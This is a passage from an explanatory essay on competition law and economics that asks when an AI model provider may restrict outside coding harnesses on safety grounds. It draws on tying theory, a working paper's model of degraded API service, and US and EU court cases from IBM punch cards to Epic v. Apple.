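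A company can sometimes get the effect of a tie through prices alone, by selling the tool for almost nothing and raising the price of the main product. Carlton and Waldman call this a virtual tie. Customers can still buy another tool, but its maker has to compete with one that is nearly free.

A company may also tie products so that it can charge heavy users more, which has little to do with excluding rivals. Suppose one customer runs 10 tasks a month, worth 50 in total, and another runs 40 tasks, worth 200. Ignoring costs, a company that charges both the same monthly fee can earn at most 200, by charging 200 and losing the small customer. If it ties the model to a tool that counts tasks, it can charge 5 a task and earn 250. Punch cards could measure computer use in the same way, because heavy users needed more cards. Carlton and Waldman would allow these ties when they have little effect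 on other toolmakers, since charging heavy users more can help or hurt society overall. AI companies seldom need a tie to do this, because an API can count usage whichever tool sends the requests.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if they stay in the market. Suppose long contracts fix the price of its model at 60, and tools still cost 20 to supply. If the company imposes a requirement that raises outside toolmakers' costs to 30, they have to charge 30. The company can then charge almost 30 for its own tool, which still costs 20, and earn nearly 10 more from each user who takes it. As with tying, this is profitable because the company can't collect the full profit through the price of the model.

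Economides (1998), in *Raising Rivals' Costs in Complementary Goods Markets*, studied companies that control an input and also compete to sell a product that requires it. The two cases were local telephone companies moving into long-distance calls and Microsoft bundling its browser with Windows. A model provider with its own coding tool is in a similar position if rival toolmakers have no good substitute for its model.

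Safety rules can also raise rivals' costs. A provider might require outside tools to pass a security review, keep extra logs or wait three months for approval. Each requirement may be sensible, but it is useful to check whether the provider's own tool has to meet it. A three-month wait hurts a start-up much more than the provider if the provider releases its own tool on the same day as the model.

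### What integration can improve

Many companies without monopolies sell products together. In *Why Do Firms Bundle and Tie?*, Evans and Salinger give the examples of left and right shoes, newspaper sections, and cars with radios. They explain that offering each item separately adds costs, even if few people want to buy it that way. Not every tie should be treated as an attack on rivals, because a company that faces real competition has no monopoly to extend and must have another reason to bundle.

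One reason for an AI company to tie its model to its own tools is compatibility. Ten tools and five versions of a model make 50 combinations to test, and each new model version adds ten more. A company that supports only its own harness can test it thoroughly and change both sides of the interface at once.

Integration can also remove a double markup, which arises when the model company and the toolmaker each add a monopoly profit. Suppose the number of buyers is 100 minus the total price, the model costs nothing to supply and the tool costs 20 to supply. A single owner would do best by charging 60 for the pair, selling 40 and earning 1,600. If two monopolists set their prices one after the other, the model company would charge the toolmaker 40, and the toolmaker would charge customers 80 for the finished product. They would sell only 20 and earn 1,200 between them. In this example, integration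 lowers the price for customers and raises the companies' combined profit.

This benefit depends on the toolmaker having market power. If competition already keeps tool prices at cost, as in the Chicago example, there is no second markup to remove. A company can't consistently claim both that the tool market is too competitive for it to gain anything from a tie and that its tie saves customers from a toolmaker's markup.

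Another advantage of tying is that it makes clear who is responsible for a fault. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, the model may have issued a bad command, or the harness may have run it without asking. If different companies make the model and the harness, each can blame the other, and neither may have the full record. A company that makes both has the full record and is responsible either way.

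A badly made outside tool can also hurt the model company's reputation, because people who lose files through the tool may blame the model. Suppose the toolmaker could prevent such failures by spending 10 on testing, which would save it 6 in lost customers and save the model company 8 in damage to its reputation. The testing would save the two companies 14 in total, but the toolmaker won't pay 10 to save 6. A company that owned both products would pay for the testing, and so would a toolmaker whose contract made it compensate the model company for failures.

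To protect its reputation, a company needs some control over outside tools, because those tools cause the damage. That control could be a contract, a warning label or a ban. The company can get the other benefits by owning a tool while still letting outside tools connect.

Carlton and Waldman would give great weight to any plausible efficiency because they doubt that courts or economists can reliably measure a tie's benefits and harms. If a company has physically combined two products, they would let a plausible efficiency defeat an antitrust challenge in all but exceptional cases, such as when internal memos show that a design change was meant only to block competitors. They would weigh the benefits and harms of contractual ties more evenly, because interfering inside a firm usually does more harm than interfering with an agreement between firms.

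Under this approach, a company that designed its model to work only with its own harness would get more deference than one that banned other harnesses in its terms of service. But Whinston found that ties built into a product's design can be the most effective at excluding rivals. A company that knew the rule could build the tie into its product to make it harder to challenge.

### Harm to buyers and harm to others

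If a coding agent deletes its user's files, the user bears the loss. Users who know about the risk will pay less for that tool or avoid it, so its maker has a reason to fix the problem. This works badly if buyers can't judge the risk, but a warning or a public rating may be enough to help them. A model provider that bans the tool takes the choice away even from people who understand and accept the risk.

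If someone uses the agent to break into a hospital's computers, the patients bear much of the loss, though they had no say in which tool the attacker bought. The attacker may even pay extra for a tool with less monitoring. Competition can make this worse, because a toolmaker that monitors carefully loses such customers to one that doesn't. A model provider therefore has a much better economic reason to control outside tools when the harm falls on third parties.

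The provider doesn't bear the patients' losses either, except through lawsuits, regulation, damage to its reputation or its own staff's concern. Owning more layers gives it more power to prevent harm, but not necessarily enough reason to. Vipra and Korinek suggest that a concentrated market might help, because companies under less competitive pressure may release products more slowly and invest more in safety research. They also warn that if much of the economy relies on one model, a single flaw could cause widespread damage. Both points concern how many companies make models, so they offer little support for closing a model to outside tools.

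Exclusion is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than what users lose. In the invented monitoring example, excluding outside tools prevented four harmful cases. If those cases would have occurred over a year, and exclusion leaves 100,000 people with a tool that each values at $50 a year less than the one they had, users lose $5 million a year. Exclusion is then worthwhile only if the four cases would have done more than $1.25 million of harm each, on average. A serious attack on a hospital could easily do that much harm, but a spam campaign probably wouldn't. The provider's extra profit doesn't count as a benefit if it is only a transfer from customers or rivals.

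### Evidence from other industries

*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) is the standard review of the evidence. It covers about 25 years of empirical studies on which transactions firms bring in-house and how this affects prices, quantities, investment and profits. Lafontaine and Slade concluded that "efficiency considerations overwhelm anticompetitive motives in most contexts". They found no strong evidence of harm even in natural monopolies and markets with very few firms.

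That is a good reason not to presume that an AI company does harm by owning several layers. But the review appeared 15 years before ChatGPT, and its finding covers most contexts, not all. Its evidence is also mainly about integration, and a company can integrate without shutting out rivals.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Spotlight* (2026) cites the review in opposing a California bill that would restrict large platforms from favouring their own products. It also cites newer studies of digital platforms. One used a field experiment to simulate the removal of Amazon's own-brand products and found that consumers would lose 5.5 percent of the benefit they get from shopping there, mostly because they would have less choice. Another found that Facebook's integration of Instagram increased demand across photography apps.

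These results support letting a platform owner offer its own products, but they give much weaker support for excluding other companies' products. If removing Amazon's products hurts shoppers by leaving them fewer choices, a model provider that removes outside tools could hurt developers in the same way. The center also quotes a review that found mixed evidence on whether a platform owner's entry harms the independent companies that sell on the platform.

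Barnett argues for restraint in AI specifically, looking mostly at partnerships, which Barnett sees as a sensible division of labour. Large technology companies supply money and computing capacity, and developers supply expertise. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, which might otherwise have struggled to enter such an expensive market. The relationship also became less exclusive. OpenAI agreed to license its chatbot to Apple in 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's only cloud supplier in exchange for a right of first refusal, and it gave up that right in October.

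Barnett also counts investments by 13 large technology companies in 648 AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly in tools and applications. The total counts firms with several of these investors more than once. The pattern still fits Barnett's view that the investors were hedging. Barnett answers the objection that Microsoft can bundle OpenAI's technology with Office by arguing that Google, Amazon and Apple can bundle too, and that customers may like the result.

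But a closed stack lacks the terms that make these partnerships look harmless, especially the freedom to deal with others. Barnett even warns that blocking partnerships would push companies into inefficient integration. If separate companies can work together so well, a provider will find it harder to argue that it must own the tool.

Barnett also argues that exclusion harms competition only if the excluded company is at least as efficient as the company excluding it. But a tie can make a toolmaker inefficient by keeping it small, as in Whinston's analysis. And even a somewhat less efficient rival may keep the dominant company's prices down.

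Vipra and Korinek worry more about the market for the models themselves. Training a leading model costs a lot and serving one more customer costs little, so they expect the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. They want regulators to stop that firm from extending its power to the applications built on its model. They wrote in 2023, and by early 2026 the market looked less like a monopoly. Anthropic had about 32 percent of business API use, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent, according to estimates that Besanson cites in an April 2026 working paper.

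Those shares suggest that many new customers have a real choice. Carlton and Waldman argue that when the market for the main product is competitive, authorities should leave ties alone, because a company that imposes a bad one will lose business. A tie poses more risk to toolmakers and customers who have already built around one model and would find it expensive to switch.

### When a provider gives rivals worse service

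In the same working paper Besanson, writing alone, sets out the mathematics behind the policy paper written with Celani, which argued for neutrality duties. The model has one provider that sells API access to rival toolmakers and competes with them through its own tool. The provider doesn't cut anyone off, but it chooses how good a service each tool gets. Customers then choose among the tools according to quality and price. (An extension covers models that only selected customers can use.)

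The main result, Proposition 1, describes the gap between the service that the provider gives its own tool and the service that it gives each rival:

q_U − q_i = (1/γ) × { α × m_U × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] − (p × ρ × η) / q_i }

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Google |
|---|---|---|
| q_U | Service quality for the provider's own tool, from 0 to 1 | To be calculated |
| q_i | Service quality for each rival tool, from 0 to 1 | To be calculated |
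| γ | How steeply the cost of better service rises | 1 |
| α | Share of a tool's quality that depends on the model service | 0.80 |
| m_U | Provider's margin on its own tool (price minus unit cost) | 0.40 |
| s_U | Market share of the provider's own tool | Not given |
| s | Market share of each rival tool | Not given |
| p | Price of API access | 0.15 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market | 0.5 |
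| η | Percentage change in ρ when q_i changes by 1 percent | 0.5 |

The part before the minus sign inside the braces represents customers won. The factor (1 − s_U) is there because better service for the provider's own tool attracts people who now use something else, and s is there because worse service for a rival sends some of its customers to the provider. Each new customer is worth the margin m_U. The part after the minus sign is lost API revenue, because rivals that get worse service are less likely to enter or stay, and those that leave stop paying p.

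The gap therefore widens when the provider earns more on its own tool or when quality depends more on the model. It narrows when the provider earns more from API access or when rivals leave more readily. In Besanson's model, leaving can mean closing down, moving to another provider or sending part of the traffic elsewhere. The provider therefore has less to gain from giving worse service to a toolmaker that can switch models in an afternoon. These predictions assume that market shares and the rival's service stay fixed, although in reality both would also change.

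The published numbers don't fit the equation. Besanson reports a gap of 0.27 for Google with 20 rivals. The term for customers won is largest when Google's tool has half the market and each rival has 2.5 percent. It then equals 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.025), or 0.084. Subtracting lost API revenue can only lower this, so the largest possible gap is less than a third of the reported figure.

Using the API market shares reverses the result. The provider's best choice is then a service level of about 0.19 for rivals and 0.08 for its own tool, a gap of about −0.11. Taken literally, this means Google would serve its rivals better than its own tool.

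The problem may come from the margin, which Besanson takes as 0.40 from company finances. The model's own pricing formula sets the margin at 1/(1 − s_U), which can't be less than 1. With that formula, the equation does give 0.27 if Google's tool has about 57 percent of the market and rivals have the rest. But Besanson gives no market share, so this explanation is only a guess.

The ranking of companies isn't reliable either. Besanson gives OpenAI a gap of 0.20, smaller than Google's, but OpenAI's values (0.75 for α and 0.50 for the margin) make its gain from winning customers larger than Google's if the two have equal market shares. The estimate that discrimination costs users $66 billion a year relies on these gaps and on assumed losses of roughly $8 to $25 per user. Besanson calls the figures illustrative, and they aren't a sound basis for deciding how much regulation is worth.

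A company that depends on API sales still has more to lose by driving toolmakers away than one that earns most of its money from its own app. By Besanson's figures, about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and its API in early 2026, while two-thirds of OpenAI's came from ChatGPT. But incentives can differ within a company. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, competes with tools whose makers buy access to the same models. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favored Claude Code over those tools.

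Incentives can also change over time. In another part of the model, the provider treats everyone equally until toolmakers have built their products around its service. It then lets their service decline until they would do just as well by paying to switch. A shortage of computing capacity could look much the same from outside. To tell the two apart, Besanson proposes sending identical requests through the provider's own product and its public API at the same time of day, and repeating this for months.

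Even a well-measured gap wouldn't reveal the provider's motive, because the equation leaves out harm to third parties. If each unit of service to outside tools carried an expected harm h that the provider wanted to avoid, the gap would gain an extra term of h/γ, for a reason unrelated to competition. Asking whether the company gave up short-term profit, a test the economist Jean Tirole has suggested for ties, wouldn't settle the matter either, because a company that turns away paying toolmakers to prevent harm also gives up profit.

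The pattern of a provider's restrictions can indicate its motive. A provider worried about harm would restrict risky tools whether or not they competed with its own, and would hold its own tool to the same limits. If it were instead trying to shut out rivals, it would restrict its closest competitors even if their safety records were good.

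## How courts test a safety defence of tying

Judges can rarely be sure why a company excluded its rivals, so they rely on rules about who must prove what. The challenger must show that a tie exists and that it harms competition or probably will. The company must then support its safety justification with evidence, and it can still lose if a milder restriction would have worked.

### The American test

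The leading American case is about anaesthetists. East Jefferson Hospital, near New Orleans, had agreed that a single firm would handle all anaesthesia in its operating rooms. When Edwin Hyde, a qualified anaesthetist, applied to join the staff in 1977, the hospital's board refused because of that contract. Hyde sued, and the case produced the test that American courts still use, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984). Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, lists four elements of an unlawful tie:

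1. The seller is offering two separate products.
2. It has market power over the first product.
3. It gives customers no choice but to take the second product from it as well.
4. The tie closes off a substantial volume of business in the second product.

Courts treat two products as separate if enough customers want to buy the second on its own for it to make sense to sell it that way. This is true even if one product is useless without the other.

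A tie that has all four elements is unlawful "per se", meaning the court condemns it without studying its actual effects. Courts accept almost no justification for price-fixing under the per se rule, but the rule is looser for ties. The challenger must first prove market power, and lower courts have sometimes accepted a business justification.

Hyde lost because the hospital lacked the power to force anything on its patients. About 70 percent of patients living in the parish went to other hospitals. Hyde could still have won by showing that the contract unreasonably restrained competition in practice, but he had no evidence that it affected prices or quality. The trial judge had found that the contract improved patient care. An appeals court rejected that finding, and the Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds.

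Many economists dislike even this limited per se rule. In *Untying the Knot*, Evans (2006) argued that courts should drop it and ask in each case whether a tie's harm outweighs its benefits.

### Why software gets a fuller hearing

That fuller inquiry is called the rule of reason, and it already applies to an important group of software ties. Microsoft had built its browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and stopped computer makers from removing it. A trial judge held that this tie was unlawful per se. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out that ruling and sent the tying claim back for a judge to decide under the rule of reason.

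The court thought judges had too little experience of such ties to condemn them without a closer look, since none of the Supreme Court's earlier tying cases had involved technologically integrated products. It also worried that the separate-products test relies on past buying habits. The first carmaker to include a starter motor would have seemed to be tying two products, because until then drivers had bought starters separately. Makers of competing operating systems bundled browsers too, even without market power, which suggested that bundling had benefits. Bundling might also help outside developers, who could rely on the browser's functions being present on every Windows computer.

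The court limited its ruling to software whose main purpose is to serve as a platform for other companies' applications. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, later took the same approach in Epic Games' suit against Apple. A model that many outside tools call through an API looks like such a platform. But Microsoft mainly argued that its bundle helped outside developers, and a model provider that bans outside coding tools would struggle to argue that its own bundle helps the companies that make those tools.

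Under the rule of reason, the argument goes back and forth:

1. The challenger shows that the restriction harms competition.
2. The company gives a legitimate reason for it, with evidence.
3. The challenger rebuts that reason, or shows that a substantially less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
4. If the reason survives, the challenger has to show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

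In Ohio v. American Express (2018), the Supreme Court made the question of whether a less restrictive alternative exists the third step of the rule of reason. It warned in NCAA v. Alston (2021) that a company doesn't have to use the least restrictive means imaginable. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the alternative would be virtually as effective without costing significantly more.

The *Microsoft* court examined the company's reasons one at a time when it ruled on a separate claim, that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. Microsoft said Windows would not stay a stable and consistent platform if computer makers could alter its desktop. Its only evidence was a complaint about "quality issues" in one of its own documents. The court pointed out that moving icons doesn't change the underlying code, and that computer makers paid for the support calls if customers got confused.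 It rejected the defence for every desktop restriction except the ban on computer makers launching a different interface that completely hid the Windows desktop.

Microsoft had also mixed browser code with operating-system code, so that deleting the browser would cripple Windows. It praised integration in general terms but never said what mixing the code achieved, and it lost on that point. Windows 98 sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another browser. Microsoft explained that the help and update features needed a technology that Netscape Navigator, the main rival browser, didn't support. The government offered no rebuttal, and Microsoft won on this one.

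An AI company could expect similar treatment. A court can test a specific claim such as "Our harness can undo a deleted folder, and outside harnesses can't", but "Our harness is safer" resembles the general praise of integration that failed. No court ever decided the tying claim itself, because the government dropped it after the appeal.

### Punch cards, salt, aerials and car parts

Companies defended ties on grounds of quality long before software. The punch cards in Posner's example came from a real dispute over IBM's tabulating machines, which it leased on condition that customers use only IBM's cards. IBM argued that a badly made card could cause errors that customers would blame on the machine. In 1936 the Supreme Court accepted that cards had to meet precise standards but saw no need for IBM to make all of them. Other companies could make suitable cards, and the US government already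 made its own for the machines it leased. IBM was free to publish specifications, warn customers about bad cards and require them to use cards that met the specifications.

International Salt leased machines that dissolved salt into brine or added it to canned food, and required customers to buy its salt. It argued that impure salt would clog the machines, which it had to maintain. The Supreme Court ruled in 1947 that the company could set a reasonable purity standard instead. Competitors sometimes sold salt that met such a standard, and nobody claimed that the machines worked worse with it. The *Microsoft* court later observed that whenever a company had defended a tie before the Supreme Court by arguing that it made the main product work better for users, the Court had answered that quality standards were enough.

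Jerrold Electronics had more success with its defence. Around 1950 it began selling community antenna systems, the forerunners of cable television, to towns with poor reception. It sold only complete systems and required customers to take its maintenance service. The equipment was delicate, few local operators knew how to maintain it, and some early failures could have ruined the reputation of the whole business. In 1960 a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that these restrictions had been reasonable when the industry was new, but not that they remained reasonable as the technology matured and others learned to work with it.

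Mercedes-Benz successfully defended a tie that had no time limit. It required its American dealers to repair its cars only with parts that it supplied or its German parent had approved. Mozart, an independent parts distributor, sued. Mercedes argued that it needed the rule to control quality and protect its reputation, and presented evidence of how carefully it inspected parts. It had to show that the rule had a legitimate purpose and that no less restrictive alternative existed. A jury accepted the defence, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1987. However, the appeals court had to decide only whether the jury had enough evidence, so another jury could have reached the opposite verdict on similar facts.

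It is easier to write a specification for a punch card than for every part that keeps a car running. For a coding harness, some requirements are easy to specify and others are hard. A provider can easily require a harness to attach a user ID to each request, keep logs for 30 days and ask before it deletes files. It is harder to specify how well a harness should resist malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and the provider might have to test every new release. A provider that wants to follow Mercedes should therefore base its defence on the properties it can't specify. If its only concern is missing user IDs, a specification would be enough, as in International Salt.

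### When competition itself is the supposed danger

Some safety arguments fail even if they are factually correct. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that stopped its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and leave the public with dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. A profession that wanted an exemption had to get one from Congress.

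The engineers' rule was an agreement among competitors, which courts often treat more strictly than one company's tie. But the limit on acceptable reasons applies to a single company too. It can argue that a restriction gives customers a better product, but not that customers are better off without competition.

An AI company's choice of words can put its defence on either side of this line. If it says, "Outside toolmakers will compete by monitoring less, so everyone is safer if we supply the only tool," it is making the engineers' argument. It does better to say, "Our harness blocked 90 of 100 harmful commands in a test, and harnesses without its controls blocked 40," because that is a claim about how well a product works, which a court can examine. If the company would refuse an outside tool that also blocked 90, its evidence supports a safety standard but not a ban on outside tools.

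The best economic argument for control is that competition can weaken monitoring when the harm falls on third parties, such as a hospital's patients. But under the rule of reason, American courts consider effects on competition and on customers in the market, so they might not count safer hospitals as a benefit in the market for coding tools. The company would probably have to argue that its own customers value a model that criminals find hard to misuse, which may be true but sounds much less important.

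### Dangerous nails and milk cartons

European courts have faced safety defences more directly. Hilti made nail guns for builders, and the nails and cartridge strips used in them. It held patents on the strips and refused to sell them to customers who didn't also buy its nails. Hilti said rival nails were substandard and could injure people, but it had never asked the British authorities to rule that those nails were dangerous.

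The EU's lower court ruled against Hilti in 1991. It reasoned that Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and making misleading claims about them, and authorities to enforce those laws. The court said that a dominant company should not remove products from the market on its own initiative because it considers them dangerous or inferior, whether or not it is right.

Tetra Pak, which dominated the market for machines that package milk and juice in sterile cartons, required customers to use only its own cartons. It cited public health, its legal liability and its reputation. The same court rejected these reasons in *Tetra Pak II* (1994) because Tetra Pak could give customers the technical specifications for suitable cartons, and enforcing health standards was the authorities' job.

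The courts had good reasons to point to public authorities. A safety regulator can test every company's product, including the dominant company's, and doesn't gain sales when it bans one. Its decisions can also be challenged. Hilti would have been judging its own competitors, and would have sold more nails each time it found a competitor's nails unsafe.

The reasoning is less convincing where no such authority exists. A model provider worried about an outside harness may not find a regulator that tests harnesses, and an attack could happen long before anyone sets one up. Hilti's gun also didn't become more dangerous to strangers when someone else bought a competitor's nails, whereas a harness can send harmful requests to the provider's own servers. The provider can therefore say that it is controlling the use of its own service.

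### What a European company has to prove now

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), a dominant company may restrict rivals if this is objectively necessary to protect the integrity or security of its services. It may also rely on a public interest such as product safety, provided that the interest is genuine and objectively defined, for example by legislation or an impartial standards process. A model provider could cite the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This would help show that its safety aim is genuine, but not that it has to exclude rivals to achieve it.

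A company that defends tying on safety grounds bears the burden of proof. Vague or theoretical claims aren't enough, and the defence fails if a measure less harmful to competition would achieve the same aim. The European Commission cites a case in which the drug company AstraZeneca claimed that its duty to monitor side effects justified its conduct. The court found the claim hard to believe, partly because no internal document supported it and AstraZeneca had behaved differently in different countries.

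A company can instead argue that its conduct creates efficiencies that outweigh the harm. It then has to prove four things:

- The benefits are real, and the company can say how large they are.
- They make up for the harm to the affected consumers.
- The company can't get them to a similar extent in a less restrictive way.
- Its conduct doesn't eliminate effective competition.

Benefits outside the market count only if the people who receive them are substantially the same as the people the restriction harms. Hospital patients and buyers of coding tools are mostly different people. A provider mainly concerned with protecting third parties should therefore rely on objective necessity.

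Courts have applied these rules to technology in two Google cases. In one, Google refused to make Android Auto, its software for car dashboards, work with an app from the Italian energy company Enel. According to The Star's *Google loses fight on Android Auto access, bodes ill for Big Tech* (2025), Google cited security and the lack of a suitable software template. The EU's highest court sided with the Italian regulator, which had fined Google €102 million. A dominant company may refuse a connection that would compromise security or is technically impossible, but the lack of a template does not in itself justify a refusal. The company may also take a reasonable time to build the connection and charge a fair price for it.

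In the other case, phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google hadn't approved, even if the device carried none of Google's apps. Google argued that incompatible versions threatened the integrity and quality of the whole system. The lower court rejected this argument, partly because Android had grown quickly and didn't seem to be in danger. It also found that Google had given no detailed evidence against the milder solution of barring makers of incompatible versions from using the Android name.

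Google appealed and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Google and Alphabet v Commission* (2026) that this part of the appeal only disputed the lower court's findings of fact, which the judges could not reopen, so they did not reassess the quality defence. The court's press release, *Google Android* (2026), gives the fine as around €4.1 billion.

The Commission had never challenged Google's right to set compatibility rules for devices that carried its own apps. By analogy, a model provider has a much better case for setting conditions on tools that use its model than for forbidding toolmakers from also offering other models.

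The European Commission adopted its guidelines on 3 September 2026. According to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, they are its first on exclusionary abuses, and it has withdrawn the enforcement guidance it issued in 2009. The guidelines don't bind the EU's courts. *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, by the law firm White & Case, describes them as milder than the 2024 draft but further from economic analysis than the old guidance. Abbott's *Competing Too Well* (2026) objects that they give the Commission wide discretion to decide when hard competition becomes unlawful. Their limits on safety defences are less new, since they rest largely on *Hilti* and *Tetra Pak II*.

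### A provider that permits only its own coding tool

Suppose a provider sells API access to its model for most purposes but requires anyone using the model in a coding agent to use the provider's own harness. The provider says outside harnesses make abuse harder to detect. A toolmaker and some of its customers sue.

In the United States, the provider would probably argue that it is refusing to supply a rival, not tying its products. That distinction could matter more than any safety evidence. Slawson describes the test that a court used when the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of cutting off competing apps. For such a claim to succeed, the company must have ended an earlier, presumably profitable arrangement with the rival while still selling the product to similar customers. It must also have given up short-term profit, with harming competition as the only conceivable reason.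 Almost any believable safety reason would therefore defeat the claim. The customers have a better case for calling it a tie, because the provider will sell them the model for coding only if they also take its harness.

If the court agrees that it is a tie, each side would need evidence on these points:

| Issue | The challengers | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Separate products | Developers choose a harness separately and use it with several models | The combination does things that users can't get by connecting an outside harness |
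| Market power | A high market share, or customers who can't easily switch | Customers who regularly move to other models |
| Forcing | Contract terms, blocked requests or deliberately poor service | A practical way to use the model for coding without its harness |
| Harm to competition | Lost sales, closures, higher prices or less choice | Toolmakers that do well with other models |
| Safety reason | Internal messages about beating rivals, or unexplained exceptions | Misuse rates for each tool, and risk assessments written before the ban |
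| Less restrictive alternative | A workable contract or test, with an estimate of what it would catch | A trial of that alternative, showing what it missed and what it cost |

The challengers should be able to show that the products are separate, since independent coding tools already have many customers. Market power would be harder to show, because a provider with a third of business API sales would be in much the same position as East Jefferson Hospital, which treated about 30 percent of the parish's patients. It might be easier to show power over customers who had built their work around the model before the ban. In a 1992 case about Kodak photocopiers, the Supreme Court accepted that a company could have power over customers who were already locked in.

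In the invented monitoring example from earlier, forcing everyone onto the provider's harness caught 12 more harmful sessions, and contracts with outside toolmakers caught six of those. Contracts that achieve half the benefit aren't virtually as effective, so the provider would get past the third step and the court would have to weigh harm against benefit. If better contracts caught 11 of the 12, the provider would probably lose. The provider therefore needs to have tried contracts, or at least to have a good estimate of what they would miss.

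In Europe the provider would first have to be dominant, which a one-third share might not establish. If it were dominant, it would bear the burden of justifying the restriction, so a lack of evidence about contracts would hurt its case rather than the challengers'. Building the restriction into the software wouldn't exempt it, because the Commission applies the same conditions to technical and contractual ties. Seriously degrading the model when customers use it with another harness can also count as forcing. Cutting off existing toolmakers could bring a separate claim, since the Commission lists disrupting supply to customers who compete with the dominant company as a possible abuse.

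### How far judges should defer to engineers

Judges aren't security engineers, and they can err in either direction. Developers lose a tool they like if a court wrongly allows a ban, but strangers may suffer harm that no later ruling can undo if it wrongly forces a provider to admit a dangerous tool. Software also changes faster than courts can rule on it. The appeals court ruled on the design of Windows 98 in 2001, and a coding harness may change every week. Some evidence is also sensitive, because publicly explaining how a provider detects attackers would help them avoid detection.

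*An Antitrust Rule for Software Integration* argues for a generous standard, based on a 1998 ruling about Windows 95 by the same appeals court. Slawson describes a related test under which a combination counts as one new product if it works better when the company joins the parts than when customers do. Slawson expects this test to protect AI agents that are deeply integrated with an operating system. A company whose model runs on the user's device could also argue that admitting cloud-based rivals would destroy the privacy that led customers to buy the product.

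But the 1998 judges were interpreting a settlement between Microsoft and the government, and they didn't decide whether the tie was lawful. In 2001 the court said the earlier ruling did not fit antitrust law if it meant judges could never evaluate high-tech product design. Courts remain very sceptical of claims that a design change harmed competition, but a monopolist still has to answer them.

Too much deference would also reward secrecy, because the provider holds most of the evidence. If judges accepted every plausible technical explanation, a provider would have no reason to measure whether its ban works. A judge can often decide the case without redesigning the product. In *International Salt*, the Court needed little technical knowledge to see that brine could be made with another seller's salt.

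A sensible compromise is for courts to defer to the provider about the danger but not about the need for exclusion. Engineers may well know best whether a harness can leak passwords, but a court can decide, as ordinary questions of fact, whether the provider tried a contract, applied the same rule to its own tool and made exceptions for favoured customers. *Jerrold* also supports more patience with new technology. A provider that has just released a much more capable model can't yet have a year of misuse data, so a court could accept a short restriction on weaker evidence. But ending the restriction on time is difficult. Jerrold's customers waited most of a decade for a judge to rule that the industry's early years were over.

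## What the app-store cases decided about security

The fullest modern court test of a safety defence for a closed system has involved the iPhone. Outside developers can normally reach iPhone users only through Apple's App Store. In 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple to end that rule and, on the same day, sued Google over its restrictions on Android phones. Both companies said they were protecting users from malicious software. Apple won on nearly every antitrust point, while Google lost before a jury and now has to distribute rival app stores through its own.

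### How Apple checks an app

*Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (Smith and Thomas, 2023) calls Apple's system a "walled garden". The system combines security checks with rules about money, and most of the checks don't require Apple to run the only store.

| Part of the system | What it does | Does it depend on a single store? |
|---|---|---|
| Code signing | Ties each app to a registered developer, so that Apple can trace malware | No |
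| Automated scanning | Looks for known malware | No. Apple also scans Mac apps that developers distribute themselves |
| Human review | Catches apps that pretend to be something else or want access they don't need | No, but Apple has to see each app before release |
| Sandbox | Keeps an app away from data the user hasn't let it use | No. The operating system does this |
| Removal | Withdraws a bad app or cancels its developer's certificate | No, if every app carries a certificate |
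| Payment rule | Sends purchases of digital goods through Apple | No. Apps that sell physical goods already use other payment systems |
| Commission | Pays Apple, usually 30 percent | No, but a single store makes it easier to collect |

Human review became the main security issue. A reviewer compares the app with its marketing description and checks whether it needs the access it requests. A tic-tac-toe game that requests access to the camera and the owner's health data fails, while a social media app may well need the camera. The trial judge found in 2021 that no computer could do this job, though today's AI models may now be able to.

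Apple also defended its payment rule on security grounds, with much less success. Its expert argued that keeping transactions in one place makes fraud easier to spot. But Apple handled at most 3 percent of in-app purchases, so larger payment companies had more data to learn from. Apple said it could confirm that a developer had delivered a digital item, but it only asked the developer. The 30 percent commission had no security function. The App Store's operating margin was about 75 percent, and Apple had no evidence that it had based the rate on the value of the technology it licensed.

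### What the 2021 trial established

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the Apple case without a jury over sixteen days. Epic's security expert, James Mickens, argued that the operating system already provides the important protection, because an app in a sandbox can't open the user's photos without permission. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, answered that people often give permission by mistake. A criminal can present malware as a dating app, ask for access to the user's photos, encrypt them and demand a ransom. The user would lose the photos even though the sandbox worked as designed. Epic never explained how an operating system could stop this.

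Human review also had weaknesses. Apple had about 500 reviewers, and its former head of app review put the error rate at around 15 percent in 2015. Reviewers can do little about apps that change their behaviour after approval. For example, in 2020 Epic submitted a Fortnite update containing hidden code for its own payment system. Apple approved the update without noticing the code, and Epic then switched it on.

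Federighi testified for Apple that Macs, which can run apps from anywhere, had a worse malware problem than iPhones, and that 110 instances of malware had got past Apple's checks on Macs in 2020. But he had said before the trial that he had no data comparing the two, and Apple had tools for collecting malware data only on Macs. The judge gave his testimony little weight.

The judge concluded that a single store improved security, mainly by making it harder to trick people into installing malware. But she also found that Apple could review an app and then let its developer distribute it elsewhere, which Federighi had confirmed. That finding favored Epic but did not win it the case.

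### Why Epic still lost

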